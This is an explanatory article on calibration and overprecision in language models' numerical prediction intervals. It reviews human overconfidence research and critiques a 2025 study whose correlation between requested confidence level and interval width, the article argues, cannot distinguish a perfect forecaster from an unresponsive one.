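# Does a language model's stated confidence track the width of its predicted intervals?

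## What does it mean for a model's confidence to track the width of its interval?

A large language model can answer a question about an unknown number with a range instead of a single figure. Someone planning a budget or a harvest needs the range at least as much as the figure, because it indicates how wrong the figure might be. Psychologists have studied such ranges in people for decades. Researchers now study them in language models to find out how far people should rely on the ranges and whether a model can gauge its own uncertainty at all.

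The weather supplies a convenient example. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 residents of Pittsburgh for the high temperature in their city one month later, in the form of two values between which they were 90% sure it would fall. Suppose a language model gets the same question and answers "54 to 86°F". Those two bounds are the model's *predicted interval*. Its *width* is 32 degrees. The 90% is the *requested level*, and it comes from whoever wrote the prompt. If the prompt instead asked the model how probable it is that the temperature falls between 54 and 86, the number in the reply would be the model's *reported confidence*. (In *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* the predicted interval goes by the name "probability interval", which keeps it apart from the confidence intervals that statisticians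 compute by formula from a sample.)

One day's weather cannot show whether the interval was any good, since a 90% interval ought to miss one time in ten. It takes many questions. *Coverage*, or the hit rate, is the share of them whose true value lands inside the interval:

$$\text{coverage at level } c = \frac{\text{number of questions with } y_i \text{ between } L_i \text{ and } U_i}{\text{number of questions asked at level } c}$$

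Here $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the lower and upper bounds for question $i$, and $y_i$ is the true value. A model is well *calibrated* at 90% if its 90% intervals have a coverage of about 90%.

Intervals usually err by being too narrow for their stated confidence. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call excessive certainty about the accuracy of one's beliefs *overprecision*, and distinguish it from overrating one's own score and from overrating oneself relative to others. They report that when people give 90% intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, describe the same fault as placing too much probability near the favoured answer, given how accurate the person is. An interval can also be too wide to be useful. One that runs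 from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the answer, so forecasters also use an interval score that adds the width to a penalty for missing.

### How much wider a 95% interval should be

*Responsiveness* is how much the width of an interval changes when the requested confidence level changes, or how much the reported confidence changes when the width does. It compares a model's intervals with each other, whereas calibration compares them with the true values. A model asked for 60% and 95% intervals for the temperature in Pittsburgh should make the 95% interval wider, because a range has to cover more possibilities to be more likely to contain the true temperature.

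How much wider depends on the shape of the uncertainty. The standard case is the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, whose spread is its standard deviation $\sigma$. An interval centred on the best guess then reaches $k\sigma$ to either side, where the multiplier $k$ depends only on the level. *3.5 Prediction intervals*, a section of a forecasting textbook, lists the multipliers. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees for the Pittsburgh forecast, they give these widths:

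| Requested level | Half-width in standard deviations | Full width if σ is 10°F | Width relative to the 60% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | 16.8°F | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.04 | 20.8°F | 1.24 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 25.6°F | 1.52 |
| 90% | 1.64 | 32.8°F | 1.95 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 39.2°F | 2.33 |

A 95% interval should be about 2.33 times as wide as a 60% one. The width grows faster at higher confidence levels. Going from 60% to 70% widens the interval by 4 degrees, while going just five points from 90% to 95% widens it by 6.4.

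We can write the width as $2k(c)\hat\sigma$, where $k(c)$ is the multiplier for confidence level $c$ and $\hat\sigma$ is the spread that the model's answers imply. Coverage depends both on whether the model translates the percentage $c$ into the right multiplier and on whether $\hat\sigma$ matches the size of its real errors. The ratio of two widths for the same question depends only on the multipliers, because $\hat\sigma$ cancels out. A model with very poor judgement about the weather could therefore still get the ratio of 2.33 exactly right.

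The ratio of 2.33 applies to the normal curve. If every value between two limits were equally likely and nothing outside them were possible, the ratio would be 95/60, or 1.58. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, it is 3.27. For quantities such as populations, where a guess may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the normal curve should be on a logarithmic scale. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, the 60% interval runs from the best guess divided by 1.79 to the best guess times 1.79, and the 95% interval uses a factor of 3.89. The wider interval is then 2.95 times the narrower in ordinary units, but still 2.33 times on the log scale. A model whose 95% intervals are 1.6 or 3 times as wide as its 60% intervals has therefore not obviously made a mistake.

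A ratio of 1 is harder to justify, but it is sometimes reasonable. If a model is certain of the answer, $\hat\sigma$ is zero and its interval should be a single point at every confidence level. The interval can also stay the same across several levels when the answer must be a whole number, since a range of vaccine doses, for example, can't widen by half a dose.

The wording of the request also matters. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) asked participants for the *smallest* interval within which they were, for example, 75% certain that the population of Burma falls. Without the word "smallest", a person could truthfully answer a request for a 60% interval with a 95% interval, since they are at least 60% sure of it. A lopsided 60% interval, which starts just below the best guess and runs far into one tail, can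 also be wider than a well-centred 95% interval. The prediction that width rises with confidence level therefore applies to the shortest or the central interval at each level.

### Having one without the other

Suppose a model answers every question about next month's temperature with its best guess plus or minus 16.4 degrees, whatever confidence level the prompt requests. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, its intervals contain the true temperature 90% of the time. A researcher who tests it only at 90% will find it perfectly calibrated, even though the width of its intervals doesn't respond at all to the requested level. At a requested 60%, its coverage is still 90%, which is thirty points too high, and at 95% it is five points too low.

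Testing at several confidence levels exposes a model that gives the same intervals at every level, provided the researcher checks each level separately. Coverage should rise from 60% to 95% with the requested confidence, but the coverage of fixed intervals stays the same. Averaging across levels can hide this failure. The mean of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 is 79, so fixed intervals with 79% coverage would match the requested confidence on average.

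Reported confidence can also be calibrated without being informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy yields a calibration error of zero. A model that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer is calibrated in this sense, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

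In the opposite case, a second model widens its intervals in exact proportion to the normal multipliers, but its answers imply a standard deviation of 5 degrees when its errors have one of 10. Its 95% interval is the best guess plus or minus 9.8 degrees, which covers about 67% of the outcomes. Its 60% interval, plus or minus 4.2 degrees, covers about 33%. The widths have the correct ratio, 2.33, but the model is badly overprecise at both levels. Real models show something similar but milder. In *QuantSightBench*, a benchmark of numerical forecasting, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) report that the three models they tested at several confidence levels widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough to reach the requested coverage.

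An interval can be responsive simply because of how it is calculated. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) builds intervals from *token probabilities*, the probabilities that a model assigns to the candidates for the next piece of text, without asking the model for any bounds. It turns the model's probabilities for different integers, which stand for possible magnitudes of the answer, into a distribution. It then selects integers in order of decreasing probability until their total probability passes the target, and the interval runs from the smallest integer selected to the largest. Raising the target can only add integers to the selection, so the interval can never shrink, but this doesn't guarantee that it contains the true value as often as it should.

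### Four tests and the sign each predicts

How a model's confidence should change with the width of its interval depends on what the prompt fixes and what the model supplies. There are four common arrangements.

| Test | What the prompt fixes | What the model supplies | Expected relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested-level | the level | the interval | width rises with the level |
| Fixed-width | the width | a reported confidence | confidence rises with the width |
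| Best-guess | one level for all questions | an interval, plus a separate confidence in its best guess | across questions, confidence falls as relative width grows |
| Free-choice | neither | both the interval and its confidence | no sign predicted |

*Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on language models, a requested-level test. The researchers told two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, to give a lower and an upper bound and to be 60, 70, 80, 90 or 95% sure that the answer lay between them. The correlation between the requested level and the length of the interval was near zero. The models never reported how sure they were, because the prompt set the confidence level. The researchers reasoned that imposing a level should be safer than asking for one, since language models generally have plenty of training in following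 instructions but none in introspection. They nonetheless describe the correlation as a measure of the model's "awareness of its own self-confidence". That interpretation goes beyond what the design directly observes, which is whether the percentage in the prompt changes the interval.

The positive sign in such a test holds when the same question is asked at different confidence levels. Across questions, width also varies with how much the model knows and with the units of the answer, neither of which depends on the confidence level.

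A test can instead fix the width and ask the model for its confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) do this with LifeEval, introduced in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The prompt gives a person's sex, an age the person has already reached, and a radius of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The model guesses the age at death and reports the probability that its guess lies within that radius of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers can check each reported confidence directly, without needing a hit rate over many guesses. For a given age and sex, the probability must rise with the radius. The same radius is also more likely to contain the true age at death for a man who has already reached 80 than for a younger man, because less uncertainty remains about his lifespan. In the Pittsburgh example, with a standard deviation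 of 10 degrees, the right confidence is about 38% for a margin of 5 degrees either way, 68% for 10 and 95% for 20.

In principle, the requested-level and fixed-width tests measure the same relationship between confidence and interval width. Hansson and colleagues illustrate this with someone who is 25% certain that Burma has at most 25 million people and 75% certain that it has at most 60 million. This person should answer "25 to 60 million" when asked for a 50% interval, and "50%" when asked for the probability that the population lies in that range. People's answers in the two formats often don't match in this way, so there is no reason to assume that a language model's will, or that a result from one format carries over to the other.

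In a best-guess test, the correlation between confidence and interval width should be negative. Suppose a model gives a 90% interval for tomorrow's high temperature and another for the high a month from now, and separately rates its confidence in its best guess for each. Because a guess about a continuous quantity is almost never exactly right, the rating only makes sense as the chance of being close, say within 5 degrees. If the standard deviation is 3 degrees for tomorrow and 10 for next month, the 90% intervals are about 10 and 33 degrees wide, and the confidence in the guesses should be about 90% and 38%. Greater uncertainty widens the interval and lowers the rating. A researcher who expected a positive correlation, as in the requested-level test, would mark a sensible model as a failure.

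Comparisons between questions usually need *relative width*, the width divided by the size of the quantity. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for the population of Montreal in 2027, and it estimated about 4.76 million, with a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. That range is 440,000 wide, about 9% of the estimate. For a town of 50,000, a range that wide would be uninformative. If "close" means within a certain percentage, confidence in the best guess depends on the spread relative to the size, so it should be compared with relative width. Relative width makes no sense for temperatures in Fahrenheit, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, but their raw widths are already comparable.

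GPT-5.1 gave a range around its Montreal figure without being asked for one, and it attached no probability to the range. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, studied intervals that people choose with no assigned confidence level. In a free-choice test, the model chooses its own range and states its confidence in it, and honest answers can produce any correlation between confidence and width. For the two temperatures, with standard deviations of 3 and 10 degrees, a model that always aims for 90% will give intervals of very different widths with the same confidence, and the correlation is undefined because confidence doesn't vary. A model that allows itself 5 degrees either way for tomorrow and 10 for next month should report about 90% and 68%, so the wider interval has the lower confidence. With margins of 4 and 20 degrees, it should report about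 82% and 95%, so the wider interval has the higher confidence. All of these answers are perfectly calibrated, and the correlation reflects only how the model chose to trade width against certainty.

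## Do people widen their intervals when asked to be more certain?

Bahaj and colleagues borrowed their requested-level test from psychology. In a study published in 1982, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people to estimate ten uncertain quantities. Block and Harper report that one of these was the total egg production of the United States. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% intervals contained the true value less than half the time, citing this study and later work by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman among their sources.

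Intervals that miss this often are far too narrow. In some experiments, they were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a normal curve, a correct 90% interval cut to 40% of its width contains the true value only 49% of the time. For example, if next month's temperature in Pittsburgh has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the narrower interval would extend 6.6 degrees either side of the best guess instead of 16.4.

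A person asked for a 90% interval might answer 6.6 degrees either way, which would be correct for a 49% interval. That person may be too sure of the forecast, or may know how uncertain it is and have ignored the "90%". Asking for an interval at a second level helps to distinguish these explanations, because someone who is merely too sure should still give a wider range at 98% than at 80%.

### Asking for 80% and asking for 98%

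In *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals* (2014), Jørgensen tested whether people widen their intervals when asked to be more certain. He hired 62 experienced software developers, at their ordinary fees, to estimate the work needed to build a small program that recommends jogging shoes based on about ten questions to the customer. Each developer listed the activities, estimated the most likely number of hours, and gave a minimum and a maximum. Jørgensen randomly assigned the developers to two groups, one of which had to be 98% confident of its range and the other 80%. He explained on the form that the actual effort should fall inside the range in about 98 (or 80) out of 100 similar situations.

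The median ratio of interval width to the developer's own most likely estimate was 0.40 in the 80% group and 0.44 in the 98% group. For a most likely estimate of 150 hours, those ratios give intervals 60 and 66 hours wide. If estimation errors were normally distributed, the 98% interval would be about 1.8 times as wide as the 80% one. Jørgensen argues for a larger ratio, about 2.5, based on the actual estimation errors in 42 software projects and 443 smaller tasks.

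The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but a sample of 62 can't show that the percentage had no effect. The relative widths had a standard deviation of 0.26 in each group. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between their means was roughly 0.13, so a true widening of 40% could have gone undetected. A widening of 80%, let alone 150%, could hardly have gone undetected.

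Each developer in Jørgensen's study saw only one percentage, so the study shows how much the percentage influences people who have no other to compare it with. Someone asked for both an 80% and a 98% range would presumably make the second one wider, if only because two equal ranges would look careless.

Teigen and Jørgensen report similar stability in five experiments on general-knowledge questions. They asked for high and low confidence levels, expressed in words as well as numbers, and the width of the intervals appeared to stay much the same. Participants also didn't believe their intervals met the level requested, and their own confidence in a 90% interval could be 50% or less.

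*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an online essay written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, describes two further experiments. In one, the widths of people's 99% intervals were statistically indistinguishable from those of their 75% intervals. Taken literally, giving the same bounds for both would imply the bizarre belief that the extra 24% of probability lies exactly at those bounds. In the other experiment, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated how many were right. Their average estimate was six, but someone who was really 90% confident in each interval should have answered nine.

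The standard interval task relies on people adopting the requested confidence level as their own. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016), in *Do we measure overconfidence?*, tested this by varying the requested level and found no effect on how confident the participants were. They also found large differences between participants, which distort the usual measure of overconfidence. Suppose a person asked for 90% intervals privately aims for 60% and has a hit rate of 55%. The usual measure gives 35 points of overconfidence, the gap between 90% and 55%, when the person's own confidence is only 5 points too high. Their finding is about confidence, though, which could in principle stay the same while widths change. The evidence on width comes from the other experiments.

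### Why the percentage has so little effect

Jørgensen argues that people ignore the confidence level because they have no method for telling 98% likely from 80% likely. Software developers get little chance to learn one at work. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, in *Better Sure than Safe?* (2004), searched more than 100 industrial projects in six organisations for ranges they could compare with the hours actually spent. About 30% of the projects had ranges for individual activities, and only three had logged the hours in a way that allowed a comparison. Without knowing how often their past ranges contained the actual hours, developers can't learn how wide a 98% range should be.

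If people completely ignored the requested confidence level, their hit rates would fall much further short of a 90% request than of a 50% one. Teigen and Jørgensen found this pattern. People were also overconfident by their own standard, since the hit rates for their 90% intervals were below the roughly 50% confidence they privately claimed.

Jørgensen suggests that people give narrow intervals because they ignore the confidence level, and that this should replace, or at least extend, the usual explanation of overconfidence. His experiment supports only extending it. It compared the widths of ranges and had no actual hours to check them against, so it can't show how much too narrow the ranges would still be if people did pay attention to the percentage.

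People may also narrow their ranges to be informative. A client who hears that a project will take between 50 and 600 hours learns almost nothing, even though the estimate is very likely true. In ordinary conversation, speakers give up some certainty to say something useful, and participants may carry that habit into the experiment. One reader, commenting on *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, guesses that everyday ranges are closer to 50% intervals. If so, that would explain why people who have just produced a "90%" interval report much less than 90% confidence in it.

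Teigen and Jørgensen conclude that researchers who want wider intervals may have to ask people what to exclude. In one experiment they asked for *improbable* upper and lower values, and in another they asked separate "more than" and "less than" questions. Nobody expects an improbable value to be a helpful estimate, so people asked for one are under much less pressure to be informative. But a trade-off between certainty and usefulness doesn't easily explain why Jørgensen's developers barely widened their intervals when the form demanded 98%, since people making that trade-off should then give certainty more weight.

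Hansson and colleagues look for the cause in memory, with what they call a naïve sampling model. On this account, a person who has to give a range for the population of a foreign city recalls a few comparable cities and treats them as if they represented all of them. Small samples rarely include the extremes. If someone recalls $n$ cases at random and uses the smallest and largest as the bounds, the share of all cases that the range covers is, on average,

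$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With four cases, average coverage is 60%. Reaching 90% would take 19 cases and 99% would take 199, far more than anyone recalls for a trivia question. A person with only four cases would already use the smallest and largest for a 90% range and have no more extreme cases to add for a 99% range, so the two ranges would be the same.

Memory sampling also explains why producing an interval differs from judging one. The extremes of a small sample lie too close together, so an interval based on them is too narrow. But a small sample gives an unbiased estimate of a proportion, so if the same person recalls four new cases and counts how many fall inside a given range, the proportion will be right on average. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found a difference of this kind in two experiments. Participants were overconfident when they produced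 intervals, but the overconfidence almost vanished when they judged the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity.

This result doesn't establish the memory explanation, since people who had ignored the level, or had deliberately aimed for a more informative interval, would also give a more realistic figure when asked for the probability outright. The simple sampling model also doesn't fit low levels well. Asked for a 50% interval, a person with four cases in mind should use the middle two, which gives a much narrower range than the outer two. But Teigen and Jørgensen found stable widths at low levels as well as high ones. Small samples from memory can explain why intervals are too narrow and why width stops growing near the top of the scale. Explaining why 50% and 90% produce similar ranges seems to require the further assumption that people give the percentage little attention.

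### What Moore and Healy correlated

Bahaj and colleagues treat the correlation between requested confidence level and interval length as a sign of self-awareness, and cite Moore and Healy in support. But Moore and Healy's experiment couldn't have produced such a correlation, because they never asked participants for intervals.

They had 82 participants take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. Before and after each quiz, the participants used sliders to divide 100% among the eleven possible scores, from 0 to 10. They did this for their own score and for that of a randomly selected earlier participant. The payment for each forecast, in dollars, followed the formula

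$$1 + 2p_s - \sum_{k=0}^{10} p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability placed on score $k$ and $s$ is the score that actually occurred. Complete certainty in the right score was worth $2 and complete certainty in a wrong one nothing. Under this rule, people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they really believe.

The researchers then computed the intervals themselves by finding the range of scores whose total probability came closest to 90%. On average, these ranges spanned 3.11 of the eleven scores and held 90.5% of the probability, but the actual score fell inside them 73.1% of the time. The hit rate was only 55.1% before the quiz, when participants knew least, and 85.6% after it. Overconfidence is generally greatest on hard tasks, in people and, as Michael and colleagues found, in language models. Moore and Healy repeated the calculation with ranges from 50% to 80% and again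 found overprecision. But because the researchers computed these ranges from probabilities participants had already given, the ranges automatically widen as the level rises, and we can't tell from them whether participants would have widened their intervals on request.

Moore and Healy correlated interval width with error. After a quiz, participants who gave wider intervals tended to make less accurate estimates, with a correlation of 0.54 for their own scores and 0.23 for other people's. The link also held among quizzes of similar difficulty. Wider intervals went with more underestimation of one's own score on the easy quizzes (0.45) and more overestimation on the hard ones (0.47). Jørgensen and colleagues propose a similar check for software estimates. If developers know which tasks are uncertain, they should give wider ranges for the tasks they estimate less accurately.

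The correlation between interval width and error is a much more plausible measure of self-knowledge than the correlation between width and requested confidence level. It is high when people give wide ranges where they know little and narrow ranges where they know a lot, which they can do without understanding what "90%" means. Moore and Healy's participants did this fairly well, though they were overprecise on average.

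A person can therefore have a reasonable sense of their own uncertainty and still write down nearly the same range for 80% as for 98%. Winman and colleagues found that people are far more realistic when they judge the probability that a given interval contains the true value than when they produce an interval themselves, so asking a different question may reveal knowledge that their intervals seem to lack. If widths stay flat, we can conclude that the requested percentage did not control them, but not that the respondent had no idea how likely the range was to be right. The same limit applies to language models, although the human experiments don't show that a model with flat widths has such knowledge.

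## What did the 2025 study of interval length find, and can its correlation show it?

In April 2025, Bahaj and colleagues gave the psychologists' interval task to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Neither was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and both are far behind the systems of late 2026, so the results are now of historical interest. But the researchers took a correlation near zero as a sign that language models in general either don't understand confidence or can't adjust it when told to.

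### How the experiment worked

The study used questions with numerical answers from three collections. FinQA, which covers the finances of large American companies, supplied 3,262. Medical exams supplied 2,058, and MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, supplied 1,606.

Each prompt combined a question with several instructions, one of which defined the bounds. At a requested level of 90%, the right answer should have a 5% chance of lying below the lower bound and a 5% chance of lying above the upper bound, so the model should be 90% sure that the answer falls between them. This definition specifies a central interval, which closes the same loophole as the word "smallest" in Hansson and colleagues' experiment.

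Another instruction told the model to put the bounds further apart the more unsure it was. This may have worked against the test, because a model also told to be "95% sure" could interpret that as calling for a narrow range. Nothing in the results shows that this happened.

The researchers tested a plain prompt and one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning. They collected five answers to each question at each of the five requested confidence levels, from 60% to 95%. They then drew one of the five answers at random for each question and level, calculated the hit rates and the correlation, and repeated the process ten times. The standard deviations they report therefore show how much the results vary when the same model answers the same questions again, but not how much they would vary with different questions.

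### Hit rates and correlations

A calibrated model's hit rate would rise by 35 percentage points between the 60% and 95% confidence levels. The table gives the hit rates at those two levels and the correlation between requested level and interval length across all five levels.

| Questions | Model | Prompt | Hit rate at 60% | Hit rate at 95% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | plain | 7.4% | 6.2% | −0.0089 |
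| FinQA | GPT-3.5-turbo | step by step | 7.6% | 7.0% | 0.0034 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | plain | 17.0% | 21.1% | −0.0019 |
| FinQA | GPT-4o-mini | step by step | 19.8% | 21.5% | −0.0006 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | plain | 49.4% | 48.3% | −0.0051 |
| Medical | GPT-3.5-turbo | step by step | 48.7% | 48.5% | −0.0004 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | plain | 60.4% | 60.3% | 0.0097 |
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | step by step | 66.9% | 68.5% | 0.0119 |
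| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | plain | 60.0% | 59.4% | 0.0030 |
| MMLU | GPT-3.5-turbo | step by step | 58.7% | 57.7% | −0.0068 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | plain | 68.9% | 67.1% | −0.0052 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | step by step | 81.2% | 79.6% | 0.0019 |

In nine of the twelve rows, the hit rate is slightly lower at 95% than at 60%. The largest rise is about four points, for GPT-4o-mini's plain answers on FinQA. All the correlations are close to zero.

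Bahaj and colleagues conclude that both models are generally overprecise, and at the higher confidence levels they clearly are. At the 60% level, however, GPT-4o-mini's plain medical answers are almost perfectly calibrated, and its step-by-step answers on MMLU contain the truth 81% of the time, far more often than requested. Averaged over the five levels, those MMLU answers have a hit rate of 80.5%, close to the average requested level of 79%, so the averages alone would hide the model's failure to adjust to the requested level.

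Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's average hit rate from 60% to 67% on the medical questions and from 68% to 80% on MMLU. It barely helped GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o-mini's gains were similar at every requested confidence level, so the model got better at the questions without becoming more responsive to the requested confidence.

### Longer intervals on harder questions

In an appendix, Bahaj and colleagues calculate a form of relative width. They divide each interval's length by the larger of its two bounds, ignoring minus signs, and average the result over the $n$ answers at a given level:

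$$\text{length score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_i-L_i}{\max(|U_i|,\,|L_i|)}$$

A range of 40 to 60 mg scores 20/60, or 0.33. So does a range of 40,000 to 60,000.

The average scores were roughly 0.46 to 0.68 on FinQA, 0.37 to 0.50 on the medical questions and 0.23 to 0.38 on MMLU, depending on the model and the prompt. The hit rates were in the opposite order, lowest on FinQA and highest on MMLU. Because the models gave relatively longer intervals on the collections where they did worse, the researchers infer that the models have some awareness of how hard a task is and of what they don't know.

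That inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. It comes from only three collections, which differ in more than difficulty. An interval that crosses zero always scores above 1 (a range from −5% to 10% scores 1.5), while an interval between two positive numbers never does. FinQA has many questions about changes, which can be negative, so some of its higher score may come from the sign of the answers. The score also levels off for very wide intervals. A range from 1 to 100 scores 0.99 and a range from 1 to 1,000 scores 0.999, although the second is about ten times as wide. A better test would check whether, within one collection, a model's errors are larger when its intervals are relatively longer. This is close to what Moore and Healy checked in people.

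The formula for the length score gives a separate value for each requested level, so the scores could also have shown directly whether relative width rises with the level. But the researchers plot the scores from all the levels together and don't report them by level.

Their interpretation changes through the paper. In the abstract, they say the missing correlation may mean that the models either don't understand confidence or can't adjust it on instruction. In the results, they favour the second explanation, because the length scores suggest that the models do register their own uncertainty. In the conclusion, they return to the first, writing that the missing correlation indicates "a lack of understanding of internal confidence". The length scores can't show which explanation is right, because a model, like Moore and Healy's participants, can give wider ranges on harder questions whether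 or not it understands what "90%" means.

### Did the models see the financial reports?

The FinQA hit rates are so low that they need a separate explanation. To build FinQA, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write questions about individual pages of company earnings reports. The task provides each question together with the text and table on its page. Many of the questions make no sense without the page. For example, "What was the net change in tax positions in 2014?" doesn't name a company.

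Singh, Kaur and Similey (2024) give another example in *FinQAPT*, which describes a system they built to find the right page automatically. The question is about total operating expenses in 2018, in millions of dollars. The answer, 41,932, comes from dividing an aircraft fuel bill of $9,896 million by its 23.6% share of total expenses. Without the page, a reader can't tell that the company flies aircraft. For their system, Singh and colleagues had to add the company's name and the year to the questions that lacked them.

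The prompt that Bahaj and colleagues describe has a place for the question but none for a report. Other researchers' results also suggest that the reports were missing. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo the questions with their reports. The model got 49% exactly right with a plain prompt and 64% with step-by-step reasoning. Singh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages retrieved from the reports, and it scored 53 to 56%. In the interval experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo was right only 6 to 7% of the time, even though it could answer with a range, which is easier to get right than a single number. The most likely explanation is that the model was not given the reports.

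If so, the FinQA results don't show that the models lack financial expertise, which is the explanation Bahaj and colleagues give. People without such expertise can often answer these questions when they have the page. Chen and colleagues found that crowd workers got 51% right and finance professionals got 91%.

The low hit rates are still a sign of overprecision. A person who is asked for a 90% range for the operating expenses of an unnamed large company should give a very wide one, perhaps from a few hundred million dollars to several hundred billion. A model that recognised what information was missing could have reached 90% coverage with ranges that wide. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer about a fifth of the time.

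### What a perfect forecaster would score

Whether a correlation of 0.01 shows that the requested level had no effect depends on the correlation a model would have produced if it did everything right. Bahaj and colleagues don't calculate that figure, but it can be worked out from the normal multipliers and a few assumptions.

Suppose a perfect forecaster answers two medical questions, one about a dose of around 50 mg and one about a red blood cell count of around 5 million per microlitre, with a standard deviation of 10% of the answer on each. As the requested confidence level rises from 60% to 95%, its interval for the dose widens from 8.4 to 19.6 mg, and its interval for the cell count widens from about 840,000 to 1.96 million per microlitre. Both intervals widen by the correct factor, 2.33.

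The ten widths (two questions at five levels each), pooled into one list, have a correlation of only 0.27 with the requested levels. The five widths for the dose are practically zero compared with the other five, so most of the variation in the list comes from the difference between the two questions, which has nothing to do with the requested level.

The general case works the same way. Let $s_i$ be the *scale* of question $i$, meaning the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty about it in the question's own units. The width $w$ at level $c$ is then $2k(c)s_i$, as before, and the factor of 2 can go because it has no effect on a correlation. Every question appears once at each level, which makes the levels and the scales independent of each other in the pooled list. With $\bar s$ for the mean scale, the covariance between level and width is

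$$\operatorname{Cov}(c,w) = \bar s\,\operatorname{Cov}(c,k)$$

The variance of the widths depends on how much the scales differ. Let $v$ be the standard deviation of the scales divided by their mean. The mean of the squared scales is then $\bar s^2(1+v^2)$. For the five levels in the experiment, the multipliers 0.84, 1.04, 1.28, 1.64 and 1.96 have a mean square of 1.994, and the square of their mean is 1.830. This gives

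$$\operatorname{Var}(w) = \bar s^2\left[1.994\,(1+v^2) - 1.830\right]$$

The multipliers have a standard deviation of 0.405 and a correlation of 0.98 with the levels. (That correlation falls short of 1 because widths grow faster near the top of the scale.) Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels $\bar s$ and leaves

$$r = \frac{0.98 \times 0.405}{\sqrt{1.994\,(1+v^2) - 1.830}}$$

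The only unknown is $v$. The last column of the table gives a sense of its size by describing an extreme case that would produce each value, in which one question's scale is so large that all the others are negligible.

| $v$ | Correlation for a perfect forecaster | One huge question among |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | (all scales equal) |
| 1 | 0.27 | 2 questions |
| 5 | 0.06 | 26 questions |
| 20 | 0.014 | 401 questions |
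| 33 | 0.009 | 1,090 questions |

Even without an outlier question, $v$ reaches 20 if the scales follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 12. Scales can easily vary that much in a collection that mixes percentages, doses, cell counts and populations.

If a forecaster's uncertainty is proportional to the size of the answer, Bahaj and colleagues' summary of the true answers implies a $v$ of at least 20 for MMLU and at least 33 for the medical questions. If none of the 2,058 medical answers is negative, a $v$ of 33 means that the largest answer is more than half of their sum. At these values, a perfect forecaster would get a correlation of at most 0.014 on MMLU and 0.009 on the medical questions, while a model that gave identical intervals at every level would get exactly zero.

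GPT-4o-mini scored 0.0097 and 0.0119 on the medical questions, slightly more than the perfect forecaster, although its hit rates show that it doesn't forecast perfectly. The correlation can't distinguish a perfect response to the requested level from no response at all. The scores for those two cases differ by about 0.009, and the standard deviation between repeated draws was 0.003 to 0.009 on the medical questions and 0.008 to 0.014 on MMLU.

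When one question has much wider intervals than the rest, the correlation would hardly change even if the model deliberately exaggerated its adjustments to width. That question supplies five of the 10,290 widths in the medical list. If the other widths are negligible, the correlation must lie between −0.016 and 0.015, however the model adjusts those five. Bahaj and colleagues report that combining several answers into one interval improved the medical correlation, but only from 0.0097 to between 0.0113 and 0.0133. A change that small could come from the intervals for one or two questions.

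### How far the calculation depends on its assumptions

Uncertainty may not be proportional to the size of the answer. Some very large numbers are famous constants, and a model that remembers one exactly will give it an interval of almost zero width. If the largest answers in MMLU are such constants, they contribute little to the variation in widths, and the relevant $v$ could be well below 20. But a perfect forecaster can reach a correlation of even 0.05 only if $v$ is no more than about 5.6.

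Differences in knowledge have the opposite effect. A model may be able to estimate one dose to within 2% and another only to within 50%, so widths vary between questions even when the answers are of similar size, which adds to the variation unrelated to the requested level. If relative width varies independently of answer size, the combined $v$ is larger than the one implied by the answers alone.

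The mean answer is a poorer guide for FinQA, because positive and negative changes can cancel out. But FinQA's questions mix small ratios with amounts such as 41,932, so a pooled list of its interval widths is likely to have the same problem.

The calculation also assumes that the researchers pooled the raw interval lengths. They define length as the upper bound minus the lower bound, and they report one correlation between length and requested level for each combination of model, prompt and question collection. Pooling the raw lengths is the natural reading of that description, but they don't say so explicitly, and the paper has no link to code that would show whether they did.

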